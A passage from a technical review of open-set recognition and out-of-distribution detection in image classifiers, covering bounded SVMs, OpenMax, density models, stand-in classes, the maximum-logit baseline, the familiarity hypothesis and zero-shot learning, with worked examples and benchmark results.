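The label $y_i$ is $+1$ for horses and $-1$ for everything else, the weights $\alpha_i$ are never negative, and a positive total means "horse". Far from all the examples, every exponential shrinks to zero and only the constant $b$ remains. If $b$ is 0.2, every distant input is labelled "horse", but if $b$ is −0.2, an input is labelled "horse" only where the nearby examples contribute more than 0.2 in total. The region labelled "horse" is bounded if and only if $b$ is negative. Mendes Júnior and colleagues push $b$ down by adding a term $\lambda b$ to the quantity that training minimises. They discard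 any setting of $\lambda$ that does not make $b$ negative.

In experiments on data ranging from handwritten digits to records of network intrusions, with 3 to 12 known classes, the bounded SVM came first on most measures. An earlier SVM that uses extreme value theory but does not guarantee a bounded region came close. Ordinary radial-basis SVMs also had a negative $b$ in most cases when trained on one class against all the others, apparently because the negative examples tend to surround the positive ones. The guarantee thus made little difference to accuracy on these data. It also does not limit the region's size, so a bounded region around the horses can still contain every zebra.

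### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) applied the idea to neural networks. They noted that the definition of open space risk does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space. Pixel distances are a poor choice, because two pictures of the same horse can differ in almost every pixel. They used the network's logits instead, and called the full list of logits for one picture its *activation vector*.

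A network's activation vector, which lists its activations for all the known classes, contains more information than its highest entry. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high activations for great white sharks, other large fish and whales, but not for baseballs. Someone can construct a meaningless pattern that the network confidently labels "hammerhead", but the pattern usually raises only the hammerhead activation, so its activation vector lies far from those of real hammerheads. *OpenMax*, which replaces the network's final softmax, measures this distance.

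1. For each class, the engineer averages the activation vectors of the training pictures that the network classified correctly. This gives the class mean.
2. She measures the distance of each of those pictures from its class mean.
3. She takes the largest distances in each class (20 in the main experiment) and fits a Weibull distribution to them, a standard curve from extreme value theory. The curve converts any distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that class.
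4. For a new picture, the program takes the classes with the highest activations (the top ten in the experiment) and reduces each of these activations in proportion to its outlier probability. It discounts the reduction for lower-ranked classes.
5. It adds up everything it removed, uses the sum as the activation of an extra class, "unknown", and applies softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. It rejects the picture if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

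Suppose a zebra gets activations of 6 for horse, 2 for dog and 1 for cat. Softmax gives "horse" a probability of 97.6%. Now suppose that the zebra's distance from the mean for horses corresponds to an outlier probability of 0.8, while the outlier probabilities for dog and cat are zero. Leaving out the discount for rank, the activation for horse falls to 1.2, those for dog and cat stay at 2 and 1, and "unknown" gets the 4.8 that was removed. The probability of "unknown" is then

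$$\frac{e^{4.8}}{e^{4.8}+e^{1.2}+e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.90$$

With ten classes under revision, the paper's discount multiplies the reduction of the top class by 0.9, which would lower this result to about 83%. (The formula printed in the paper makes the reduction shrink as the distance grows. The surrounding text describes the opposite, and the steps above follow the text.)

When activations are negative, the calculation can assign "unknown" a very low probability even for a clear outlier. For example, a chair might have logits of 0.5, −3 and −3 and be a certain outlier for all three classes. Without the discount, all three activations would become 0 and "unknown" would get their original sum, −5.5, giving it a probability of about 0.1%. Each known class would have 33%, so only the confidence threshold could reject the chair. The problem should be rarer with a thousand classes, where the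 ten highest activations are likely to be positive.

Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of activation vectors. This helps with inputs such as the scaled-up noise that makes ordinary networks nearly certain, because scaling up the noise moves its logits further from every class mean. It does not help if a zebra produces the same activations as a typical horse, because the zebra is then just as close to the horse mean.

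Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network trained on the thousand ImageNet classes of 2012. The test set contained 50,000 pictures from these classes, 15,000 pictures from 360 classes that ImageNet had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 "fooling" images built to get confident answers from a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more than the plain network, a gain of 12.3 points, but the plain network is a weak comparison because it cannot reject anything. Half of the images to be rejected were artificial, and OpenMax was especially good at rejecting those. Bendale and Boult say it is unlikely to reject classes that differ only slightly from known ones, such as an unfamiliar species of shark.

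### Density models

Bayes' rule suggests a more direct approach: train a model to estimate the density $p(x \mid \text{known})$, then reject every picture whose estimated density is low. Modern generative models, which learn to produce new pictures like those in training, can compute or approximate such densities for whole images.

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the densities can be higher for foreign images. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, and it gave SVHN's house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own pictures, including those it had trained on. A detector that rejects low densities would do worse than chance on this pair. The same happened with other kinds of generative model and other pairs of datasets, such as clothing for training and handwritten digits as the foreign images. However, a model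 trained on house numbers gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 pictures.

Their explanation concerns variance. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model treats each number in a picture as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Up to a constant, the negative log density is then half the square of each number, summed over the picture. Training pictures average 0.5 per number. Foreign pictures with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average 0.125, so the model gives them a higher density, even though it describes the training data perfectly. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the foreign pictures' log density is higher by about 1,152. Pictures of house numbers have a similar mean to CIFAR-10 pictures and a smaller variance, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that reducing an image's contrast raised its density.

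A detector could accept only typical densities, rejecting unusually high ones as well as unusually low ones, as Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in a later paper. In the toy model, a uniformly grey picture with every number at 0 has the highest density, but the model would almost never generate it, because the squares of the numbers in a generated picture add up to about 3,072. This test would work here, but it cannot separate two kinds of picture whose densities overlap.

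Other researchers studied what determines these densities. Serrà and colleagues, in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that simple images get high densities, and used the size of the compressed image file to correct for this. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argued that these models mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most photographs regardless of subject. On both accounts, the problem lies in the models or how they are used, so a better model might still work.

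*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, by Le Lan and Dinh, raises the more basic difficulty that a density depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a quantity $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $x=0.1$ and $x=0.9$ have equal densities. Recording $x^2$ instead loses no information, but it makes the density at the first value nine times that at the second. A rule that rejects low densities would therefore treat the same two inputs differently depending on whether someone recorded $x$ or $x^2$. Open space risk has a similar weakness, because volumes also change with the choice of measurements.

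A ratio of two densities does not have this problem, because a change of scale affects both in the same way. Bayes' rule calls for such a ratio, between $p(x \mid \text{known})$ and $p(x \mid \text{new})$. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) uses a ratio whose second model is trained on corrupted pictures to capture the background that the ratio is meant to cancel out. But the designer must specify what to compare the known classes with, and the known classes alone do not supply it.

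### Stand-ins for the unknown

Several methods provide that comparison by using *stand-ins*, which are examples or learned points that represent the unknown classes during training. Even for OpenMax, Bendale and Boult recommend choosing the settings with a sample of pictures from outside the known classes.

The easiest stand-ins for unknown classes are real pictures of other things. An engineer can label them all "other" and train the network with one additional output, but the network must then learn to group furniture, food and trucks into a single class. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija and colleagues (2018) instead kept only the known classes as outputs and trained the network to give each of them the same probability for every stand-in. With three known classes, the target for a picture of a chair is one third each. Outputs of 0.943, 0.0285 and 0.0285 have a loss of 2.39,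 while equal outputs have the minimum loss of 1.10. They called this the *entropic open-set loss*. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used the same kind of target with large and varied collections of outside data. They also applied their method to density models and reduced the error with house numbers.

Other methods try to make stand-ins for unknown classes from examples of the known ones. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal et al., 2018) started from a real training picture and used a generative model to find a similar picture that the classifier no longer assigned confidently to any known class. It then used these generated pictures to train an additional "unknown" output. PROSER needs less computation because, instead of generating pictures, it mixes the network's internal features for two training examples from different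 classes, such as a horse and a dog.

In *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, Chen and colleagues (2020) use learned points instead of examples to represent what lies outside each known class. For the class "horse", the network learns a *reciprocal point* that represents everything except horses, and the score for "horse" rises with distance from that point. A second loss term limits this distance, which keeps the known classes within a bounded region. Inputs that resemble none of the known classes should then fall near the middle of that region, close to the reciprocal points.

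Stand-in classes cover only some of the new classes that may appear. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions for chairs and trucks may still label a zebra as a horse with high confidence. To test for this, an evaluator needs new pictures of the stand-in classes as well as pictures of classes that the network never trained on, either as known classes or as stand-ins.

### Classes that the stand-ins do not cover

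Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on ImageNet in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They used three different ways of dividing its classes into known, stand-in and never-seen classes.

- In the first test, the known classes are breeds of dog, the stand-ins are other four-legged animals, and the never-seen classes are devices, vehicles, food and the like.
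- In the second, the known and stand-in classes are both hunting dogs, and the never-seen classes are other four-legged animals.
- In the third, all three sets come from the same broad groups, so the never-seen classes closely resemble the known ones.

They trained networks of the same design without stand-ins, with one "other" output, and with the entropic open-set loss. The table shows the AUROC in percent when they used the highest softmax value for a known class to reject new classes.

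| Test | Classes to reject | No stand-ins | "Other" output | Entropic open-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stand-in classes | 78.1 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| First | Never-seen classes | 88.1 | 88.8 | 96.6 |
| Second | Stand-in classes | 70.2 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Second | Never-seen classes | 77.3 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| Third | Stand-in classes | 73.6 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Third | Never-seen classes | 80.1 | 81.0 | 83.4 |

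The entropic loss raised AUROC by 18 to 22 points on new pictures of the stand-in classes. On never-seen classes, it gained 8.5 points in the first test, 4.5 in the second and 3.3 in the third. The objection is largely right, though the stand-ins had some effect beyond their own classes. In the first test, training on four-legged animals helped the network reject vehicles and food. The "other" output gained almost nothing on never-seen classes and slightly worsened the result in the second test, which suggests that how stand-ins are used matters as well as which pictures are chosen. The entropic loss also lowered accuracy on the known classes by one to two points in the second and third tests.

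Mixed features did no better. Adding PROSER to a network trained without stand-ins changed the AUROC on never-seen classes by −0.1, +2.5 and −0.6 points in the three tests. Bisgin and colleagues did not test reciprocal points or generated pictures like those of Neal and colleagues, so their results don't show whether these methods help.

In the same experiments, OpenMax rejected never-seen pictures much better than softmax in the first test, where they showed devices and food, but hardly better in the third, where they showed close relatives of the known classes. Bisgin and colleagues measured how many known-class pictures a system still names correctly when its threshold lets through a fixed share of never-seen ones. In the first test, at a share of 1%, a network trained without stand-ins reached 31.9% with softmax and 55.4% with OpenMax. Combining OpenMax with the entropic loss gave 58.6%.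 In the third test, the softmax network gave so many never-seen pictures the maximum score that no threshold could keep the share down to 1%. At a share of 10%, it named 54.0% of known-class pictures correctly, compared with 54.6% with OpenMax and 57.4% with OpenMax and the entropic loss. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method they tested gave a reasonable improvement over a softmax threshold when known and new classes are alike. Other researchers have found that better-trained ordinary classifiers match many specialised methods.

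Tuning is also difficult. Bendale and Boult fitted their curves to the 20 largest distances in each class, and found that using more made the network reject too many known pictures. Bisgin and colleagues used a newer network and a different measure of distance, and got their best results with 250 to 1,000 distances, depending on the test and the training method. They saw no clear pattern in the best settings and concluded that each new dataset or application needs its own search. They searched using known and stand-in classes, which are all an engineer would have, but this can favour settings that suit the stand-ins better than the classes that later appear.

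## The view that a strong ordinary classifier is enough

The methods in the last section all add something to an ordinary classifier. When Bisgin and colleagues tested several of them on new classes that resembled the known ones, none improved much on a softmax threshold. Some researchers conclude that effort should go into the classifier itself. On this view, a network that classifies horses and dogs more accurately will also respond less strongly to zebras, so an engineer who wants to reject zebras should train the best ordinary classifier she can and set a threshold on one of its outputs.

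### The maximum softmax value and the maximum logit

The score usually used to detect novel inputs is the classifier's highest softmax value, with a lower value indicating a more novel input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They stressed that it is misleading as a probability, but a threshold can still work if familiar inputs generally score higher than novel ones. Their network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top value of 0.91, which as a probability would mean 91% confidence that the noise showed a particular digit. The same value still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits scored even higher.

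How well the order held up depended on the data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 separated its ten classes from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A classifier trained on fifteen newsgroups reached only 75% on posts from five others, and a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text reached 61% on blogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the known inputs that a network had misclassified, which tend to get low values. For CIFAR-100, that removed about a fifth of the known pictures, so a deployed detector would probably do worse than the reported 91% against scenes. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the baseline as hard to beat five years later.

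The *maximum logit score* is the highest logit before the softmax. The horse and the chair both had a softmax value of 0.943, but their highest logits were 9 and 0.5, so this score separates them.

### The correlation with accuracy

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were better at naming known classes also tended to be better at rejecting new ones. The opposite had seemed possible, since a very accurate network might fit its known classes too closely. They trained a small network on the standard benchmarks, holding back some classes of each dataset as new. They tested the softmax baseline and two versions of the reciprocal-points method, each with five choices of known classes. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between known-class accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

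That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to distinguish from digits of unseen classes, while small photographs of many kinds of objects are hard for both tasks. These differences could produce a high correlation even if improving a particular classifier did not help it detect new classes.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the data fixed and changing the network. Vaze and colleagues took networks of several designs that others had trained on the thousand standard ImageNet classes, and tested them on two sets of a thousand new classes. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for new classes close to the known ones (the "hard" set) and 0.63 for more distant ones (the "easy" set). Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relation with accuracy accounts for about 77% of the variation in AUROC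 on the hard set and 40% on the easy one. Among ResNets alone, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but it had already been trained on pictures from some of the "new" classes.

### Retraining the baseline

If accuracy and novelty detection rise together, better training should improve the baseline. Vaze and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, treating 20 as known and 180 as new. Each row in the table includes the changes from the rows above unless it replaces them. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the network.

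| Change | Known-class accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from earlier papers, 30 epochs | – | 57.7 |
| 100 epochs | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Maximum logit in place of softmax | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random alterations of the pictures | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, with restarts of the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5 | 78.4 |
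| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |

The baseline gained 25.3 points in total. Vaze and colleagues attribute the first 11.2 to longer training, because the figure that almost every earlier paper quoted came from a network trained for only 30 epochs. Many of the improvements reported for specialised methods were therefore improvements over an undertrained classifier.

The best specialised method in the comparison was the version of reciprocal points that also generates confusing examples. The improved training raised its AUROC on TinyImageNet from the published 78.2% to 82.5%, just below the retrained baseline's 83.0%. Over six benchmarks, the two methods' averages differed by 0.03 points.

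This equality doesn't extend to every method. The retrained baseline reached 93.6% on CIFAR-10, below the published 95.0% of OpenHybrid, which adds a density model to the classifier. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's results when training for 600 epochs, whereas the published results used 10,000. The method of Neal and colleagues, which generates images of unknown classes, did worse than the baseline, reaching only 62.6% on TinyImageNet even with better training of its classifier.

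### Similar new classes and numerous new classes

A detector can do well on many older benchmarks without responding to differences in class, so Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which controls how close each new class is to the known ones.

For ImageNet, they used the tree of categories that organises the dataset, in which "elephant" lies under "mammal" and "mammal" under "vertebrate". They measured the path from each candidate class to every known class, added up the lengths, and picked a thousand classes with small totals for the hard set and a thousand with large totals for the easy one. For birds, they used labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species $u$ has a list $m_u$ of how often each attribute appears in its pictures, and its similarity to the known species is

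$$s(u) = \max_{c \,\in\, \text{known}} \frac{m_u \cdot m_c}{\lVert m_u\rVert \, \lVert m_c\rVert}$$

A new species is therefore hard if it closely resembles even one known species. The benchmark also covers cars and aircraft. A hard new aircraft is a different variant from the same family as a known one, such as an Airbus A330-300 when the A330-200 is known.

On ImageNet, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.7% for the easy set and 72.8% for the hard set. Reciprocal points did slightly better, with 79.3% and 74.0%. On birds, the maximum logit did better than reciprocal points, with 88.3% compared with 83.5% for easy species and 79.3% compared with 75.5% for hard ones.

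The number of new classes mattered much less than their similarity to the known ones. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly chosen new ImageNet classes from one thousand to ten thousand, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points, although openness, the older measure of difficulty, rose from 18% to 59%. The easy and hard sets have the same openness, but their AUROCs differ by about six points.

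The definition of AUROC explains this. If each of $K$ new classes supplies the same number of test pictures, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k$$

where $A_k$ is the AUROC for class $k$ alone. Suppose it is 60% for zebras and 95% for chairs, which gives an average of 77.5%. A test with ten animals as difficult as zebras and ten pieces of furniture as easy as chairs has the same average. If donkeys that are as difficult as zebras replace the chairs, the average falls to 60%, although the number of new classes hasn't changed.

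*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the difficulty with new classes that resemble known ones the "familiarity trap", because a network tends to confuse the two with high confidence. To predict how well a detector will work, an engineer therefore needs to know which new classes will appear, and knowing how many there will be helps little.

### Calibration and the length of feature vectors

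Vaze and colleagues offer two reasons why accurate classifiers should detect novelty better. One is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly names 90% of the pictures to which it gives a top softmax value of 0.9. For a predicted class $\hat y$ and confidence $p$, this means

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With unlimited training data, a network that minimises the usual loss would be perfectly calibrated. A network with fewer test errors is presumably closer to this ideal, so its low confidence should be a more reliable warning, including for inputs from new classes.

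The last step of this argument is weak because calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. A perfectly calibrated classifier could still be overconfident about every zebra. The argument holds only if the network responds to zebras as it does to hard-to-classify pictures of horses and dogs.

The other reason concerns the network's *features*, the numbers it computes just before the logits. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$ and $w_k$ the list of weights for class $k$, the logit is (leaving out a constant)

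$$w_k \cdot \Phi(x) = \lVert w_k\rVert \, \lVert \Phi(x)\rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two lists, taken as vectors. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles every logit. Suppose this changes the logits from 2, 0 and 0 to 4, 0 and 0. If the first class is correct, the training loss falls from 0.24 to 0.04. If the second is correct, the loss rises from 2.24 to 4.04. Training therefore favours long feature vectors for clear examples and short ones for doubtful examples.

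A picture of a new class should then also get a short vector if it resembles a doubtful example. This is the same assumption as before, but here measurements support it. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average vector length for these classes and for the four new ones. The two averages started close together, but the known-class average grew much more during training. Length alone was a good novelty score. The maximum logit retains this information better than softmax, whose top value is close to 1 whether the highest logit leads the others by 10 or by 20.

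### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed the *familiarity hypothesis* to explain the short vectors. It holds that networks like these detect new classes mainly by the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by the presence of new ones.

Suppose a network has detectors for hooves, a mane and a brown coat, each of which adds 3 to the logit for "horse". A brown horse scores 9 and a chair scores 0. A zebra scores 6, because it has no brown coat. Its stripes don't affect the score, because telling horses from dogs didn't require the network to learn a stripe detector.

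Four kinds of mistake follow from this account.

- A white horse also scores 6, so the network cannot separate it from the zebra.
- A brown horse whose hooves are hidden behind a wall scores 6 as well, and a threshold that rejects the zebra rejects it too.
- A picture with a brown horse and a zebra side by side scores 9, because the horse supplies all the familiar features, and the zebra goes unnoticed.
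- Someone who wants to hide a new object from the detector can add familiar features to the background.

Dietterich and Guyer looked for direct evidence inside trained networks. In a network with six known CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceeded an activation of 1 for a known-class picture, compared with six for a new-class picture. They then trained a network on eight kinds of object, such as boats and trains, and blurred the main object in each known-class picture to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 pictures of seven new kinds of object, the features that normally signal a known object accounted for almost all of the variation in the novelty score. In the picture with the lowest top logit, these features lowered the logit by 6.2 and all the others by a combined 1.3.

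They also tested three predictions, one of them by blurring known objects as a form of extreme occlusion. This reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, close to chance. The drop agrees with the hypothesis, but a blurred object is unlike anything in training, and the detector was already weak before the blurring.

They also predicted that training on additional classes would improve detection, because the network would learn more specific features. With ten known and ten new CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other eighty classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. Pictures from new classes still activated fewer features than those from known classes, as expected under the hypothesis.

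The third prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class mean. This distance weights features the same way for every class, even features irrelevant to that class. The maximum logit did beat it, by 88.3% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10 and by 73.2% to 51.5% on the hard ImageNet set. But in figures that Vaze and colleagues collected for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on six outside datasets, the Mahalanobis distance did better, averaging 84.1% to the maximum logit's 80.8%. The direct measurements of features support the hypothesis better than the comparison with Mahalanobis distance does.

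Later work has followed up the predicted weaknesses. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) studies deliberate attacks on scores of this type.

### Methods at ImageNet scale

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared methods for training a network and scoring its outputs, first on small datasets and then on large ones. On the small datasets, the best training method was outlier exposure, which trains the network on pictures that stand in for unknown inputs. With the maximum logit as the score, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 98.6% at rejecting pictures from six other datasets, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training. On tests with held-out classes, outlier exposure averaged 93.6% and ordinary training 90.3%.

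This advantage disappeared on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table gives the AUROC in percent for the hard new classes, again with the maximum logit.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.1 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Reciprocal points with generated examples | 74.6 | 75.5 | 83.6 | 77.7 |
| Outlier exposure, pictures of places | 75.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.2 |
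| Outlier exposure, varied web pictures | 72.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 66.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the stand-ins. On the small datasets, the stand-in pictures resembled the pictures the network later had to reject, and detection became worse as the two groups became less alike. Suitable stand-ins are much harder to find for ImageNet, whose thousand classes leave room for very many kinds of new class. The table supports this view, as it is good evidence that specialised training is often unnecessary, and such training did harm on birds.

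They also recommend scores that depend on the length of the feature vector, such as the maximum logit and the energy score. At this scale, however, the benefit for detecting new classes was negligible. On hard ImageNet classes, the maximum softmax value reached 75.0% and the maximum logit 75.1%. The maximum logit was better at separating ordinary photographs from paintings, drawings and other renditions of known classes (86.7% against 80.5%), but this doesn't help in open-set recognition, where the classifier should accept such renditions.

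Wang and colleagues also found that detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but worsened with it on large ones, which complicates the original correlation. Their experiments mainly changed how a network was trained, while the ImageNet experiments of Vaze and colleagues changed its design, so both findings could be correct. The relation between accuracy and detection would then depend on how accuracy is improved.

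### Whether accuracy is sufficient

*Open-Set Recognition* has the subtitle "A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?", and Vaze and colleagues concluded that they had too little evidence to answer no. Others have based practical advice on the correlation. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), for example, describes raising known-class accuracy as a simple and effective way to improve open-set recognition.

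The advice can be sound even if accuracy is not sufficient. Better classifiers tend to be better detectors, but that correlation doesn't show that the best of them are good enough. The network with an AUROC of 72.8% on hard ImageNet classes classified 78.8% of known-class pictures correctly. If its scores for known and new pictures formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures would also accept about 78% of the hard new ones. Vaze and colleagues warn against relying on such models alone, and note that the trend looks less clear where accuracy is already very high.

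Training choices can also change detection with little effect on accuracy. *Label smoothing* trains the network towards less extreme targets, for example 0.9 for the right class with the rest shared among the others. On TinyImageNet, it added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 points of AUROC. Earlier changes had added 18.2 points of accuracy but, with the same score, only 8.8 points of AUROC, so smoothing evidently affected the scores in a way that accuracy does not measure. On the other small benchmarks, however, Vaze and colleagues found that no smoothing worked best.

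*Mixup*, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and their labels, can have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues added it to training on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC on six outside datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. They suggest that splitting the target between two classes lowers the highest logit. On held-out classes, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%, so testing only with those classes would not have revealed the drop.

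Some recent results fit the original correlation. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), networks that classify epileptic seizures from brain recordings identified known types correctly only 55% to 74% of the time. The maximum softmax value detected unknown types with an AUROC of 55.1%, and the energy score did so with 64.2%. The paper attributes this limited detection to the classifier.

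In other studies, accuracy and detection have not risen together. *RSAJEV* (2026) describes a classifier of aerial and satellite pictures that named only 27.4% of known-class pictures correctly and tended to be more confident on new classes than on known ones. Yet the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the network's internal features, separated known from new classes with an AUROC of 91.5%. Naming pictures by comparing the same features with stored examples raised accuracy to 89.4%, so the network had learned useful features, and the fault was in the step that turned them into class names. Good features may therefore explain why accuracy and detection usually rise together, but a network can have good features and still have low accuracy. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a specialised loss greatly improved the detection of unknown attacks on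 computer networks but reduced known-class accuracy somewhat.

Even with a good classifier, the choice of score can matter. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compared nine scores on photographs of African and Swedish animals. On the African set, the maximum softmax value reached 93.1%, about one point below the best. On the Swedish set, it reached 91.2%, while NNGuide, a score that uses the nearest training examples, reached 97.8%. But the score that came first on the African set fell to 80.6% on the Swedish one, and another was below chance there, at 45.8%. The maximum softmax value was seldom the best choice in this comparison, but it never failed badly.

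*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a better score could combine a network's features before and after weighting. A network learns small weights for features that don't help to separate its known classes, so those features barely affect the logits. If a network has a stripe detector but gives it a weight near zero for "horse", a zebra's stripes will barely change the horse logit, although they distinguish zebras from horses. Rabinowitz and colleagues report significant gains over earlier methods across several network designs.

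*GHOST* (2025) also goes back to the features, fitting a separate Gaussian to those of each known class and using it to rescale the logits. This reduces the influence of feature length, which the maximum logit relies on. The tests in *GHOST* show that open-set performance can vary dramatically between classes, so a strong classifier can have a good average and still detect novelty poorly for some known classes.

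## The view that new classes should be described in advance

A network trained on horses, dogs and cats barely responds to a zebra's stripes, but a description of zebras can make the stripes evidence for that class. Researchers in generalised zero-shot learning therefore compare each picture with descriptions of both known and new classes, instead of judging it to be new only because it fits the known classes poorly. They disagree about whether to use a separate gate to decide if a picture belongs to a known or a new class, or to score all classes on the same scale.

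### Scoring a class without examples

The simplest method is to train one detector for each attribute, using pictures of known classes. In *A Gating Model for Bias Calibration in Generalized Zero-shot Learning*, Kwon and AlRegib (2022) give the example of a system that is trained on horses and striped cats and then given a description of a zebra as a horse with stripes. The system can learn hooves and manes from the horses, and stripes from the cats.

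Suppose the detectors for hooves, mane and stripes return numbers from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). The descriptions use the same scale, with (1, 1, −1) for horse, (1, 1, 1) for zebra and (1, −1, 1) for okapi. If the detectors return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for a picture, the system can multiply each number by the matching entry in a description and add up the results. "Zebra" gets 2.4, "horse" 1.0 and "okapi" 0.8, so the answer is "zebra", although the system had no pictures of zebras in training.

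Many methods also learn how to weight the comparison. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Global Semantic Consistency for Zero-Shot Learning*, write the general form as

$$F(x, y) = \theta(x)^{T} M \, \phi(y)$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$, $\phi(y)$ is the description of class $y$, and the matrix $M$ sets how strongly each feature counts towards each attribute. Training chooses $M$ so that known-class pictures score highly with their own descriptions. The engineer can then insert the description of a zebra for $\phi(y)$.

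The weak point is $M$, which comes from known classes only. If every horse-shaped animal in training had a plain coat, the stripe detector might return −0.2 for a zebra instead of 0.7. "Horse" would then score 1.9 and "zebra" 1.5. Mistaking new animals for known ones in this way reduced accuracy on new animals from 73.4% to 0.4% when Chao and colleagues pooled known and new classes.

Attributes also take work to prepare. The standard animal dataset has 85 for each class, and the bird dataset has 312. *Word vectors* are descriptions that take less work to prepare. A program computes a list of numbers for each word from a large collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The engineer then needs to supply only the name "zebra", but its vector may contain little about what zebras look like.

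Chao and colleagues measured how much the quality of the description matters. They replaced the word vectors with "ideal" descriptions, made by averaging the visual features of real pictures from each class. They scored the results by the area under the seen-unseen accuracy curve, which has a maximum of 1. With 1,000 known and 1,000 new ImageNet classes, word vectors reached 0.04. Averages from one picture per class reached 0.08, from ten pictures 0.20 and from a hundred 0.25. Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled pictures of all 2,000 classes reached 0.35. On birds, averages from two pictures did as well as the 312 attributes, at 0.34. So an engineer who can find even a few photographs of a new class should use them, though the class is then no longer new in the strict sense.

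### Socher and colleagues' gate

In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer* (2013), Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues built a system that handles a mixture of known and new classes using a gate in front of two classifiers.

The system represents each class name as a word vector of 50 numbers, computed from Wikipedia text. A two-layer network maps each picture's 12,800 features into the same space, and training minimises

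$$\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{known}} \;\sum_{x \,\in\, X_y} \lVert w_y - \theta_2 \tanh(\theta_1 x) \rVert^2$$

where $X_y$ is the set of training pictures for class $y$, $w_y$ is the vector for its name, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the network's weights. Pictures of dogs therefore end up near the word "dog". If cats are a new class, their pictures end up in the same region, close to "dog" and "horse" and far from "ship", but not as close to "dog" as most pictures of dogs. The gate has to detect this difference, and Socher and colleagues tried two outlier detectors for it.

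The first detector places a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, around each known class's word vector. It gives a yes-or-no output, classifying a picture as new if the density at the picture's position is below a threshold for every known class.

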